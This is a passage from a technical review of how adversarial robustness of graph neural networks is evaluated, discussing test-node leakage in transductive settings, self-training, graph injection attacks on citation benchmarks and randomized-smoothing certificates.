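Gosch and colleagues combined self-training with adversarial training at a budget of 100%, which let the attacker change as many edges as the graph contains. The resulting GPRGNN correctly classified 82.0% of the test papers on clean Cora and 81.7% under a PGD attack with the same budget. The most damaging of the four attacks they tried, which greedily changes one edge at a time, only reduced accuracy to 80.6%. Accuracy on Cora-ML started at 81.8% and never fell below 80.9%, and on CiteSeer it started at 71.8% and never fell below 71.0%. A GCN trained the same way on Cora lost accuracy rapidly as the attacks grew.

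Gosch and colleagues explain the result as follows:

1. The first model predicts a subject for every test paper from its text and its genuine citations. These predictions become the pseudo-labels.
2. While the second model trains, the attacker rewires the graph so heavily that citations are no longer a reliable guide to the pseudo-labels. The second model does best by relying on text.
3. Its MLP then learns which pseudo-label belongs to which text, including the texts of the test papers.
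4. In the test, the attacker changes only citations. The texts are the same as in training, so the model repeats the pseudo-labels.

The citations therefore influence the second model's answers only through the pseudo-labels.

The five-paper graph shows how this can go wrong. Paper T has a feature of +0.1 and the pseudo-label "databases". A second model that ignores citations can reproduce this label by moving the boundary between the subjects from 0 to, say, +0.3. It then classifies T correctly whatever the attacker does to T's citations. But it will also misclassify a new robotics paper with a feature of +0.2 as a database paper, even if that paper cites only robotics papers.

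The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The predictions barely depend on the edges, yet they are as accurate as those of a GNN that uses them, and the pseudo-labels are an obvious source of the missing information. But Gosch and colleagues don't report this GPRGNN's accuracy on papers absent from training. An MLP that learns from more than 2,000 pseudo-labelled texts should pick up some general knowledge of each subject's vocabulary, and that part of its accuracy would carry over to new papers. The experiment shows that a trained model can get an almost perfect transductive score without using the graph, but not how much of the 81.7% comes from memorisation.

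### Results on unseen papers

For their inductive experiments, Gosch and colleagues left a tenth of the papers out of the training graph and added them only for the test. They used as many labelled papers as before and the remaining papers as unlabelled training data. The main attack was PR-BCD, a version of PGD that works on a random block of possible edges at a time and so needs much less memory. The table gives accuracy before and after a PR-BCD attack with a budget of 25%. Adversarial training used a budget of 20% and, on the citation graphs, included self-training.

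| Dataset | GCN, normal training | GPRGNN, normal training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9% → 44.1% | 81.8% → 52.0% | 79.9% → 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% → 38.0% | 83.5% → 46.6% | 82.5% → 69.0% |
| CiteSeer | 72.0% → 38.0% | 74.2% → 45.9% | 72.6% → 64.3% |
| PubMed | 77.4% → 39.3% | 78.8% → 42.7% | 80.4% → 68.8% |
| WikiCS | 75.1% → 30.2% | 72.8% → 50.0% | 73.2% → 54.1% |
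| Squirrel | 41.9% → 6.9% | 40.4% → 15.3% | 38.4% → 28.9% |

The adversarially trained GPRGNN is the most robust model in every row, so the method is useful even when the test papers are new. On Cora, its accuracy under attack is 22 points higher than the standard GCN's. But attacks now lower its accuracy by 8 to 19 points, depending on the dataset.

Accuracy falls less if the attacker can change no more links at each paper than half the number it has. Gosch and colleagues developed an attack with this limit, LR-BCD. When they used it for both training and testing on CiteSeer, the GPRGNN's accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 70.1% at a budget of 25%.

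It is tempting to subtract the inductive scores from the transductive ones and call the difference leakage. Under PR-BCD with a budget of 25%, the GPRGNN scored 81.6% on Cora in the transductive test and 66.3% in the inductive one. The corresponding figures are 81.7% and 69.0% on Cora-ML, and 71.7% and 64.3% on CiteSeer. The differences are 15, 13 and 7 points, but they are not clean estimates of how much leakage inflated the scores, because several other things changed as well:

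- **Training budget.** The transductive model trained against changes to 100% of the edges and the inductive model against changes to 20%. A model that trains against stronger attacks has more reason to ignore edges in either setting.
- **Split.** In the transductive test, nearly all the unlabelled papers were test papers. The inductive models trained on a smaller graph and used a different set of pseudo-labels.
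- **Attacked papers.** The attacker targeted about nine-tenths of the papers in one test and one-tenth in the other. The budget is a percentage of the links at the targeted papers, so 25% stands for very different numbers of changes, with different opportunities to damage several papers at once.

The training budget could matter a great deal, because an inductive GPRGNN trained at a budget of 100% might stop using citations and rely entirely on text. Attacks on edges would then have little effect, and the model's robust accuracy would be close to the accuracy that text alone allows on new papers, which could be above or below 66.3%.

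The inductive models' learned weights support this. After adversarial training with PR-BCD at 20%, the GPRGNN gave most weight to $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ and some to $\gamma_4$, while the weights for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. Two steps can lead from a paper to a neighbour and back, so $\gamma_2$ largely weights the paper's own text. The model had therefore suppressed much of the information from neighbouring papers, even though there was no leakage. After training with LR-BCD, which leaves half of each paper's links intact, the model still used information from neighbouring papers.

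A model can learn to ignore edges just because the attacker in training has too much freedom. It then loses any accuracy the citations would have added on unseen papers, but loses very little in the transductive test because the pseudo-labels already include the information from the citations.

### Self-training without test papers

Gosch and colleagues also tested self-training inductively, which helps to explain the first experiment. No test paper has a pseudo-label in this setting, so any benefit must have another cause. These are the robust accuracies on CiteSeer under PR-BCD with a budget of 25%:

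| Model | Normal training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.0% | 45.5% | 43.8% |
| APPNP | 40.2% | 43.9% | 44.5% |
| GAT | 35.7% | 48.0% | 59.8% |
| ChebNetII | 45.6% | 48.4% | 57.8% |
| GPRGNN | 45.9% | 57.6% | 64.3% |

APPNP combines information from near and distant neighbours in fixed proportions. GAT learns a weight for each link, and GPRGNN and ChebNetII learn weights for different distances.

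Self-training made every model 3 to 12 points more robust. One plausible reason is that CiteSeer has only 120 labelled training papers, and pseudo-labels for the unlabelled ones let a model learn more from text and depend less on a few citations. Whatever the reason, the gain from self-training in the transductive experiments is probably not all leakage.

The GCN's results are particularly relevant because Xu and colleagues also used a GCN. Its entire gain on CiteSeer came from self-training, and adversarial training reduced that gain by 1.7 points. On Cora, self-training raised its robust accuracy from 44.1% to 48.7%, and adversarial training added just 0.4 points. The transductive experiment showed the same pattern, but here there were no test papers in training. The transductive comparison of the four training methods is therefore good evidence that adversarial training does little for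 a GCN, but it is weak evidence that the GCN had memorised anything.

Adversarial training helped the more flexible models more. On CiteSeer, it added 12 points for GAT, 9 for ChebNetII and 7 for GPRGNN, compared with 0.6 for APPNP. Small differences between these figures mean little, since each is an average over three random splits with standard errors of up to about 5 points.

The inductive experiments on Cora and CiteSeer do not include adversarial training without self-training, so they can't show what it achieves by itself. Results on OGB-arXiv, a larger graph of about 170,000 papers, provide some evidence. All its training papers have labels, so there are none for self-training to label. Gosch and colleagues trained with LR-BCD at a budget of 5% and tested at 10%. Under LR-BCD, the robust accuracy of APPNP rose from 48.4% to 54.0%, and that of GPRGNN from 52.3% to 53.5%. Under PR-BCD,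 APPNP improved from 46.9% to 50.4%, but GPRGNN declined from 50.3% to 48.4%. Both models also lost some clean accuracy. Adversarial training can evidently help without pseudo-labels or leakage, but the gains are modest and inconsistent, and here APPNP, the model with fixed proportions, benefited more.

### An exact comparison

Measuring the effect of leakage would require two models that differ only in whether the test papers were used in training. Deleting the test papers from one training graph is not enough, because this would also shrink the graph and reduce the number of pseudo-labels.

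A fairer design would divide the unlabelled papers at random into two equal groups, P and Q. Both models would train on the same labelled papers, but the first would also train on P with pseudo-labels, and the second on Q with pseudo-labels. The researcher would then attack the papers in P on the full graph and compare the two models' accuracy on them. This test is transductive for the first model, except that the graph contains some extra papers, and inductive for the second.

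The experiment would have to hold the following fixed:

- the labelled papers, and the number of unlabelled papers and pseudo-labels
- the model design, the initial weights and the rule for when training stops
- the type and budget of the attacks in training
- the papers under attack in the test, the perturbation set and the effort that goes into the search

Each model needs its own attack, since an attack designed for one model may be weak against the other. Repeating the test with P and Q swapped, and over many random divisions, would average out chance differences between the groups.

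The comparison should also include clean accuracy. If the first model is 3 points more accurate on P before the attack and 12 points more accurate afterwards, then 9 points of its advantage after the attack are due to robustness. A third model could train with P in the graph but without pseudo-labels for it. This would show how much a model learns from the clean texts and citations, and how much from the pseudo-labels.

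Gosch and colleagues do not pair any of their comparisons in this way. Their results show that a leaked transductive test can be nearly useless for measuring robustness, but not how large the error usually is.

### Why stronger attacks do not reveal the problem

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 GNN defences and found that researchers had tested virtually all of them against attacks that were not tailored to the defence. To check whether the reported robustness held under stronger attacks, they designed adaptive attacks for seven of the most popular defences. All seven lost a large part of their reported advantage, and most were no better or only marginally better than an undefended GCN.

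One of the seven, SVD-GCN, keeps only the dominant patterns in the table of edges before classifying. Nettack performs badly against it because this removes most of the edges that Nettack adds. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how well each possible change fits the dominant patterns and concentrated on changes that would survive this step. By changing 5% of the edges, their evasion attack reduced SVD-GCN to 9% accuracy on Cora-ML. The first working version of the attack took about three days to develop, whereas an attack on another defence, Jaccard-GCN, took half an hour.

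In cases like this, a better search lowers the score because the perturbation set contains damaging graphs that the earlier attacks missed.

Leakage is a different problem. If a model stores the clean graph, even an exhaustive search of the perturbation set would find no damaging graphs. The transductive GPRGNN comes close to this, so its score is probably an accurate estimate of its worst-case performance on those papers. It would be a mistake to expect the same performance on other papers, and a stronger attack on the original ones cannot correct that mistake.

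One could instead let the attacker change the texts, since the GPRGNN appears to recognise papers by their text. If rewriting a few words made it fail, that would fit the explanation but not prove memorisation, because a model that relies on text for good reasons would also do worse. Lei and colleagues compared models under attacks on text and on edges, keeping the test papers out of training in the evasion experiments, and found that models that resist one kind of attack tend to be vulnerable to the other.

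A weak attack can still overstate a model's robustness when the test papers are held out of training. In the inductive tests of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, a GCN on Cora-ML kept 58.5% accuracy under PR-BCD with a budget of 10%, but only 42.0% under their evolutionary attack, EvA. EvA also reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained models more than PR-BCD did. A better attack might therefore also reduce the GPRGNN's accuracy below the 66.3% that Gosch and colleagues measured with PR-BCD.

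Mujkanovic and colleagues did not include adversarial training among their seven defences, so their results are not direct evidence for or against the claims of Xu and colleagues. They remarked that evasion is mainly of interest for inductive learning and poisoning for transductive learning, which Gosch and colleagues argued in detail a year later.

### Later studies and the settings they use

Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the inductive setting for their main experiments, citing the memorisation problem. They also report transductive results for completeness. The table compares the two settings for normally trained models on Cora-ML, with a budget of 15%. The transductive column gives the range over three attacks.

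| Model | Transductive, three attacks | Inductive, PR-BCD | Inductive, EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 58.7–60.8% | 52.7% | 37.7% |
| GPRGNN | 53.0–55.2% | 53.2% | 37.0% |

The GCN's robust accuracy is at least 6 points higher in the transductive setting than in the inductive one. The GPRGNN's transductive results are about the same as its inductive result under PR-BCD, though they vary by around 10 points between splits. The two settings differ most in how the attacks perform. The three attacks' results are within about 2 points of each other in the transductive setting, but EvA does far more damage than PR-BCD in the inductive setting.

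Memorisation is not a convincing explanation for these differences. Normal training uses neither pseudo-labels nor attacked graphs, so it does not particularly encourage the models to tie the test papers to fixed predictions. The graph available in training may matter in other ways. For example, an inductive model must handle new papers and citations even before an attack, which could make it more vulnerable. The attack's search may also be harder in one setting than in the other. As in the experiments of Gosch and colleagues, too many things change at once to identify the cause.

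Lei and colleagues use one setting for evasion and the other for poisoning. For evasion, they train on 60% of the papers and hold out 20% for validation and 20% for testing. For poisoning, they keep all the papers in the graph and label 10% for training. The best defences against evasion include the edge filter GNNGuard, when it uses features from a modern language model, and a language model that they fine-tuned to classify a paper from its text and those of its neighbours. Against poisoning, GPRGNN, APPNP and a related design called EvenNet perform best, and the fine-tuned language model loses its advantage.

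These rankings do not show how the setting affects a given model, because the attacks, their budgets and the number of labels also differ. Lei and colleagues changed these deliberately, since they designed the two tests to answer separate questions. The attacks on edges in their main tests are also not adaptive. For evasion, they computed the attack against a GCN and applied the resulting graph to every model, so a defence may rank highly because it handles attacks on GCNs well.

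Transductive evasion tests, such as those of Ngo and colleagues, may be only slightly misleading when they involve ordinary GNNs without pseudo-labels, whose accuracy still drops sharply under attack. The risk is greatest for flexible models that combine self-training with strong adversarial training, because adversarial training encourages them to ignore the edges and self-training lets them rely on memorised pseudo-labels instead.

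### Measuring what a GNN has memorised

Robust accuracy can only hint at memorisation. *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, introduces a direct measure called NCMemo. It compares models that trained with a node's label with models that trained without it. For a node $v_i$ with label $y_i$ in a labelled training set $S$, the memorisation score is

$$\mathcal{M}(v_i)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal{T}(S)}\left[\Pr[f(v_i)=y_i]\right]-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mathcal{T}(S\setminus v_i)}\left[\Pr[g(v_i)=y_i]\right]$$

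Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the training procedure. The models $f$ learn from the full set, and the models $g$ learn from the same set without $v_i$. Each term is the average probability that the models assign to the correct label of $v_i$. If $f$ assigns it 0.95 and $g$ assigns it 0.90, the score is 0.05, and the label was easy to infer from the rest of the data. If $g$ assigns it only 0.20, the score is 0.75, and the high probability from $f$ is mostly due to memorisation. The memorisation rate is the percentage of nodes with a score above 0.5.

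Training new models for every node would take too long, so the experiments test many nodes at once. They divide the labelled nodes into a shared group, a candidate group and an independent group. One model is trained on the shared and candidate nodes, and the other on the shared and independent nodes. The score compares the two models on the candidate nodes. This keeps the models comparable in the same way as the groups P and Q above.

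To test the effect of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to have the same label, the researchers trained three-layer GCNs on five artificial graphs with node features from Cora and homophily levels of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The main result is that the memorisation rate was highest when neighbours had different labels and fell to zero at a homophily level of 1. The rate also increased during training, particularly on the graphs with low homophily.

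The proposed explanation is that a GNN keeps using edges even when they are misleading. If a paper's neighbours are all about other subjects, averaging over them gives the wrong answer, and the model can fit the correct label only by storing it as an exception. If the neighbours share the paper's subject, the model can infer the label without storing it. GNNs were also more likely to memorise a node if nodes with similar features had different labels.

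This may matter for adversarial training. Genuine citations mostly connect papers on the same subject, but attackers often add links between papers on different subjects, so a heavily attacked training graph can resemble the artificial graphs with low homophily. A model trained on such graphs might memorise more labels. However, the experiments used clean graphs, and a GPRGNN, unlike a GCN, can reduce its dependence on edges.

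NCMemo measures memorisation of labels, whereas a transductive test would be misleading if the model memorised the clean graph. In NCMemo's definition, $f$ and $g$ use the same features and edges and differ only in the labels they learn from. If both models stored the entire clean graph and restored it whenever an attacker changed it, they would be perfectly robust, but the stored edges would cancel out in the subtraction. A test paper's true label is also absent from training, so there is no label to remove.

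One could adapt the measure by replacing the true label with the pseudo-label. The models $f$ would train with the pseudo-labels of some test papers and the models $g$ without them, and the score would compare how often each predicts those pseudo-labels on an attacked graph. A large difference for the GPRGNN would be direct evidence that it has memorised pairs of text and pseudo-label. To detect stored edges, $f$ and $g$ would have to train on different edges, for example with and without a paper's genuine citations.

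## Graph injection attacks and the choice of test split

The attackers in the experiments above could add or delete citations between existing papers. In practice, few people can change the reference list of a published paper, and it is much easier to publish a new one. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies graph injection attacks, which add new nodes and edges but leave the existing ones unchanged. In a citation graph, the attacker adds fake papers with links to the papers under attack. On a social network, the attacker could register fake accounts.

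### What the attacker may add

Let $A$ be the table of edges among the existing nodes and $X$ their features. An injection attack produces

$$A'=\begin{bmatrix}A & V\\ V^{\top} & A_I\end{bmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{bmatrix}X\\ X_I\end{bmatrix}$$

The attacker chooses $V$ (the links between existing and new nodes), $A_I$ (the links among the new nodes) and $X_I$ (the new nodes' features), but can't alter $A$ or $X$. The rules usually limit the number of new nodes and the number of edges each can have. They also require the new features to lie within a fixed range, such as that of the genuine data.

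Two fake papers are enough to flip the prediction for T in the five-paper graph. The averaging rule ignores the direction of a citation, so a fake paper that cites T becomes one of T's neighbours. The highest feature among the genuine papers is +0.9. Adding one fake paper with this feature changes T's average from −0.4 to (0.1 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.9) / 4 = −0.075, so the prediction is still databases. Adding a second raises the average to +0.12, and the prediction becomes robotics.

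On real data, the attacker usually has no access to the target model, so they train a substitute, or surrogate, on the same graph. They choose which existing nodes to link the fake nodes to, adjust the fake nodes' features to maximise the surrogate's errors, and then use the resulting graph against the target.

Yongqiang Chen and colleagues prove in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that injection can do at least as much damage as rewiring on the same budget, for a simplified GNN without non-linear functions or a defence. Wherever a rewiring attacker would link paper $u$ to paper $v$, the injecting attacker adds a fake paper linked to both and chooses its features so that the prediction for $u$ changes by the same amount. The attacker can then adjust those features to do more damage.

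### Deleting every unfamiliar paper

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) provides datasets, attacks and defences for comparing models under common rules. Its version of Cora has 2,680 papers and 5,148 edges. When all the test papers are under attack, the attacker may add 60 fake papers with up to 20 edges each, for a total of up to 1,200 new edges, or 23% of the number already in the graph.

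The benchmark is inductive, but suppose someone ran the same attack transductively, with all 2,680 papers in the training graph. The following defence would then be perfect:

1. During training, store a list of the 2,680 papers.
2. At test time, the graph has 2,740 papers. Delete the 60 that are not on the list, together with all their edges.
3. Run an ordinary GNN on the rest.

Since the attacker could not change $A$ or $X$, deleting the fake papers restores the clean graph. The predictions are then the same as before the attack, and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. The attacker's budget makes no difference, because the defence deletes all the fake papers, whether there are 60 or 60,000.

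This is a special case of the memory wrapper from the general proof, but it needs far less storage. The wrapper must store edges to restore them, whereas a list of names is enough here. If the new nodes come last in the table, as in the formula above, the defender doesn't need the names and can keep the first 2,680 rows.

The defence is consistent with a lemma by Zou and colleagues, which states that injection can affect any model that uses edges and does not depend on the order of the nodes. The lemma guarantees only that the model's prediction for some node differs between some graph and a larger graph containing that graph. A stored list can therefore protect the one graph in the test and leave the model vulnerable on others.

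The KDD Cup 2020 competition used this transductive setting. Attackers could add up to 500 nodes to a citation network of more than 600,000, and hundreds of teams submitted attacks and defences. Zheng and colleagues object that the test nodes were available during training, without their labels, so defenders could "simply memorize benign nodes and identify the injected nodes". They raised this objection two years before Gosch and colleagues published their proof, but did not test it experimentally.

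The competition's results suggest that most defenders did not exploit the weakness. Zou and colleagues report that the best submitted attack reduced the target models' accuracy by 3.7%, and that their own attack, TDGIA, reduced it by 8.08%. Neither attack would have had any effect if every target model had deleted the unfamiliar nodes.

### Genuine papers are unfamiliar too

The benchmark's actual split uses 60% of the papers for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. On Cora this gives 1,608, 268 and 804 papers. If the defender stores a list of the training and validation papers, the attacked test graph contains 864 papers not on the list, of which 804 are genuine and 60 are fake.

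Deleting all 864 removes every paper the model is supposed to classify, while keeping them all gives no protection. The defender has to distinguish fake papers from genuine ones by something other than their absence from the list, such as their text or citation patterns. A real academic database would face the same problem.

Giving the defence a list of the papers that count towards the score can accidentally bring the shortcut back. Fake papers are never on that list, so the defence could delete every new paper that isn't on it. A careful evaluator would collect predictions for all new papers, including the fake ones, and exclude the fake ones only when computing the score.

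### What the benchmark's leaderboard found

Zheng and colleagues give the attacker more information about the data than the defender. The attacker knows the whole graph and all labels except those of the test nodes, and may query the target model a limited number of times, but doesn't know the defence. The defender knows only the graph without the test nodes, and doesn't know which nodes will be fake.

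The table shows some of the results on Cora with all 804 test papers under attack. It gives each model's accuracy on the clean graph and under the most damaging of five injection attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| RobustGCN with adversarial training | 86.07% | 84.43% |
| GAT with adversarial training | 85.57% | 84.55% |
| RobustGCN | 84.83% | 74.58% |
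| GAT with GNNGuard | 65.67% | 65.67% |
| GCN with layer normalisation | 83.58% | 59.45% |

RobustGCN is a GCN variant that represents each node by a mean and a variance. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers at each node to limit the effect of extreme inputs. For adversarial training, Zheng and colleagues repeatedly injected 20 fake nodes to attack the training papers and adjusted the model on the resulting graph.

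Adversarial training raised RobustGCN's accuracy under the worst attack by almost 10 points. The model had no access to the test papers during training, so the gain can't come from memorising them. However, all five attacks were designed against a GCN surrogate and then transferred to the other models. An adaptive attack might reduce the scores further.

GNNGuard's accuracy was exactly the same under every attack, probably because it cut almost every edge, including genuine ones, rather than because it identified all the fake papers. Its accuracy of 65.67% is not much higher than the 61.75% that Chen and colleagues report for a text-only model on the same version of Cora. If it did cut almost every edge, GNNGuard is robust without memorisation but loses most of what citations contribute.

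These figures also show how much a list of genuine papers could distort a transductive leaderboard. Every model with such a list would score its clean accuracy even under attack. The GCN would then trail the adversarially trained RobustGCN by only 2.5 points instead of 25. Assuming that clean accuracy is similar in both settings, the list could raise the GCN's score by about 24 points but the RobustGCN's by less than 2, so the leak would help the least robust models most.

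The split also affects the scores in a way unrelated to memorisation. Nodes with few neighbours are easier to attack, because a fake neighbour makes up a larger share of the information they receive, so a model looks more robust when the test set contains many well-connected nodes. Zheng and colleagues therefore ranked the nodes by their number of edges, set aside the top and bottom 5%, divided the rest into three equal groups and drew a tenth of all nodes from each group for testing. On Cora, the test nodes in the three groups have 1.53, 2.96 and 5.23 edges on average. SPEIT, the winning attack of KDD Cup 2020, reduced the GCN's accuracy from 79.10% to 48.06% in the first group, but only from 89.93% to 88.55% in the third.

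### Recognising fakes by their content

A defender who can't use a list can still look for papers that differ from their neighbours. Chen and colleagues found that this works well against ordinary injection attacks. As an attacker adjusts a fake paper's features to do more damage, the paper becomes less similar to the one it targets. Edge filters such as GNNGuard therefore remove many of the fake links.

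The researchers then designed attacks that avoid detection. They measured how well a node $u$ fits in with its neighbours by

$$h_u=\mathrm{sim}(r_u,X_u),\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j\,d_u}}$$

where $N(u)$ is the set of neighbours, $d_u$ is the number of edges at $u$, and sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. The attack maximises the target model's loss plus a weight $\lambda$ times the average of $h_u$ over the fake nodes. A larger $\lambda$ makes the fake nodes harder to detect but less damaging to models without a defence.

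On Cora, the most accurate similarity-based defence had an accuracy of 85.74% on the clean graph and 83.44% under ordinary TDGIA. When TDGIA was modified to also keep the fake papers similar to their neighbours, accuracy fell to 56.95%. A version that chose its links with the same aim reduced it to 42.18%, well below the text-only model's 61.75%. The defence had done well against ordinary TDGIA because that attack did not preserve this similarity.

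In a transductive test, a defender with a list of the genuine nodes can identify a fake paper because it isn't on the list, so making the paper's text more convincing would not help the attacker.

### The case for evasion, inductive and black-box tests

Chen and colleagues use the same setting as the benchmark: evasion, inductive and black-box, which means that the attacker doesn't know the target model.

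They prefer evasion to poisoning because nobody has a good definition of an unnoticeable change to a graph. People can usually tell whether an altered photograph still shows the same object, but they can't check a graph this way. An early proposal was to keep the distribution of the number of edges per node unchanged, but an attacker could do that and still produce a completely different graph by shuffling the papers' texts among the nodes. If the attacker has poisoned the training graph, the defender also has no clean data for comparison. The defender can't rely on training accuracy to detect the poisoning either, since a GNN can fit even random labels, as they found in the experiment described earlier. They use memorisation as an argument against poisoning tests and do not discuss the recall of clean test nodes.

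Zheng and colleagues' objection to poisoning applies whether or not the defender has the original graph. A defender who has it can train on it and ignore the poisoned one. Otherwise, the defender can't tell whether the poisoned graph is close to the original, so there is little point in requiring the attacker to keep it close.

Chen and colleagues use the inductive setting because they study evasion, where an attacker changes the test graph and so makes it differ from the training graph. They add that academic networks grow daily, so a useful model must handle new papers anyway. Because of this setting, they exclude defences such as ProGNN, which learn transductively and can't be adapted to it. Their results therefore don't show how much these defences benefit from having the test nodes in training.

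Zheng and colleagues argue that black-box tests are realistic because they think the most common case is a model that its owner has already trained and deployed in secret. They accept that a defence should not depend entirely on secrecy, which is a reason to add adaptive attacks to a benchmark of this kind.

### The settings of other injection studies

Early injection attacks, such as NIPA and AFGSM, were poisoning attacks. Zou and colleagues point out that these require the defender to retrain the model for each attack. The defender also can't use a list of the training nodes to identify the fake ones, because the list includes them. KDD Cup 2020 used evasion attacks instead but kept the test nodes in the training graph, and Zou and colleagues followed its rules. The benchmark and Chen and colleagues later used inductive tests.

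Much of the other research focuses on the attacker. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trains a generator to produce the features and edges of a single fake node. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning, in which the attacker improves by trial and error. *Let Graph be the Go Board* (2022) takes a similar approach without a surrogate and tests it on eight datasets.

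*JANUS* (2025) treats stealth as a precondition for a successful attack and generates fake nodes that match the distribution of the original data. *PEANUT* (2026) needs access to the target model's internal representations of the nodes, but does not need a surrogate model or repeated optimisation. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that its attack, with small budgets, causes more misclassifications than earlier attacks on several types of GNN.

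The labels "black-box" and "evasion" do not specify whether the target model trained on the clean test nodes. This omission matters a great deal when someone cites the accuracy that remains after an attack as evidence that a defence works. It matters less when comparing attacks, since all the attacks target the same model. Training on the clean test nodes also can't explain why an attack succeeds, because extra clean data would normally help the defender. The emphasis on stealth in *JANUS* makes sense only if the defender has no list of the genuine nodes.

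No injection study appears to have trained the same model in both settings and measured how much the transductive one inflates robust accuracy. The closest evidence comes from the rewiring experiments in the previous section, which change existing edges instead of adding nodes. The 24 points above for the GCN estimate what a deliberate node list could achieve, and ordinary GNNs do not contain such a list. The comparison between groups P and Q from the previous section would also work here, with fake papers in place of changed edges.

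### Information that remains in an inductive split

Even when test nodes are kept out of training, a model can still recall some of them if the dataset contains the same paper twice, because one copy can end up in training and the other in the test set. Zheng and colleagues therefore used versions of Cora and CiteSeer without duplicates. They also replaced the original word indicators with numerical summaries of the text, because they considered the original features a source of leakage.

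Knowing that the training graph is clean gives the defender a less obvious advantage. An injection attack can't change the links between a test paper and the training papers, so the defender can trust those links and ignore all others.

Paper 11 from the proof section is a database paper. Its feature is +0.1 and it cites paper 2, whose feature is −0.8, so its average is −0.35. A single fake paper with a feature of +0.8 that cites paper 11 raises the average to about +0.03, which flips the prediction to robotics. If the defender ignores links to papers outside the training graph, the average returns to −0.35. With a GNN of several layers, the defender would classify each new paper separately, using only the training graph, the new paper and the links between them. Injection attacks then can't change the prediction, because fake papers don't enter the calculation.

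This defence is perfectly robust to injection even though the model had no access to the test papers. An attacker who could delete paper 11's citation would defeat it, so an inductive split is a weaker safeguard in injection tests than in rewiring tests.

Using these links is not data leakage, because a real defender would also have the old graph. But the method's accuracy depends on how many links lead to old papers. In the benchmark's version of Cora, about 70% of the papers are in the training or validation set, so most test papers probably link to at least one of those. In a database that has grown rapidly since the last training run, many new papers would mainly cite other new papers, and the defender would have to classify some of them from their text alone. The method also fails if the attacker published fake papers before the training run, a case that evasion tests exclude by assumption.

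None of the ten models on the benchmark's Cora leaderboard uses this rule explicitly. A trained GNN could still learn to rely more on familiar neighbours than on new ones, and this would not be visible in its overall score. Researchers could check for this by reporting robust accuracy separately for test papers with many, few and no links to the training graph.

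## Certified defences evaluated on inputs seen in training

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks because a certificate covers every attack in the perturbation set, but leakage still affects them. A certificate for a memorised test input can be valid, but an average over such inputs overstates how often the model could be certified on new ones. Most certificates in this section come from randomized smoothing, which is easiest to explain with images.

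### Smoothing an image classifier

Let $f$ be an ordinary image classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise to an image many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. The noise for each pixel value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a prediction as follows:

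1. Classify a small number of noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Classify many new copies, for example 100,000, and count how many fall into that class.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the class's true share of the vote. The bound may be wrong with a small probability, for example 0.1%.
4. If $p$ is above one half, certify the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, abstain.

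Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share $p$ of the area lies. The radius is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The earlier image example instead limited the change to each pixel.

The formula comes from a worst case. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, all its noisy copies move with it. Among all classifiers that give the winning class a share $p$ of the copies before the move, the worst one gives it a share of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$ afterwards. That share stays above one half as long as $r$ is smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

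With 100,000 copies and a 0.1% error level, the radius grows with the vote like this:

| Copies in the winning class | Lower bound $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24σ |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26σ |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

The last row shows the largest radius the method can certify for any model with 100,000 copies, which is 3.81σ. Even if all the copies agree, the true share could be slightly below 1, so the method uses a lower bound. This bound is the share $p$ at which 100,000 agreements in a row would have a probability of exactly 0.1%. Solving $p^{100{,}000}=0.001$ gives $p\approx 0.99993$.

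### How recall reaches the ceiling

The lookup from the proof section returns the label of the nearest stored test image. Let $x$ be a test image and $z$ the nearest stored image with a different label, at a distance $d$. A noisy copy of $x$ is closer to $z$ than to $x$ only if the noise moves it more than $d/2$ in the direction of $z$. Noise in any single direction has standard deviation $\sigma$, so, ignoring other stored images, the share of noisy copies that get the correct label is $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$. The formula then gives a radius of $d/2$.

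If $d$ is 8 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, a wrong vote requires noise of eight standard deviations in one direction, which will practically never happen in 100,000 draws. All the copies therefore get the same label, and the certified radius is 3.81 × 0.5, or about 1.9. This is the largest radius the procedure can give, even though the lookup hasn't learned what a dog or a cat looks like.

This certificate is valid because the proof makes no assumption about how $f$ was trained, and the lookup returns the same label for every image within 1.9 of $x$. A new photograph would also get a valid certificate or none, because the procedure would count the votes for that photograph.

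Certified accuracy is an average of such results. For $n$ test images with labels $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{CA}(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ R(x_i)\ge r\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and as 0 otherwise. If the test images had no influence on the model, this is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a new image from the same source gets a correct prediction with a radius of at least $r$. If they did influence it, the estimate can be too high even though every certificate in the sum is valid.

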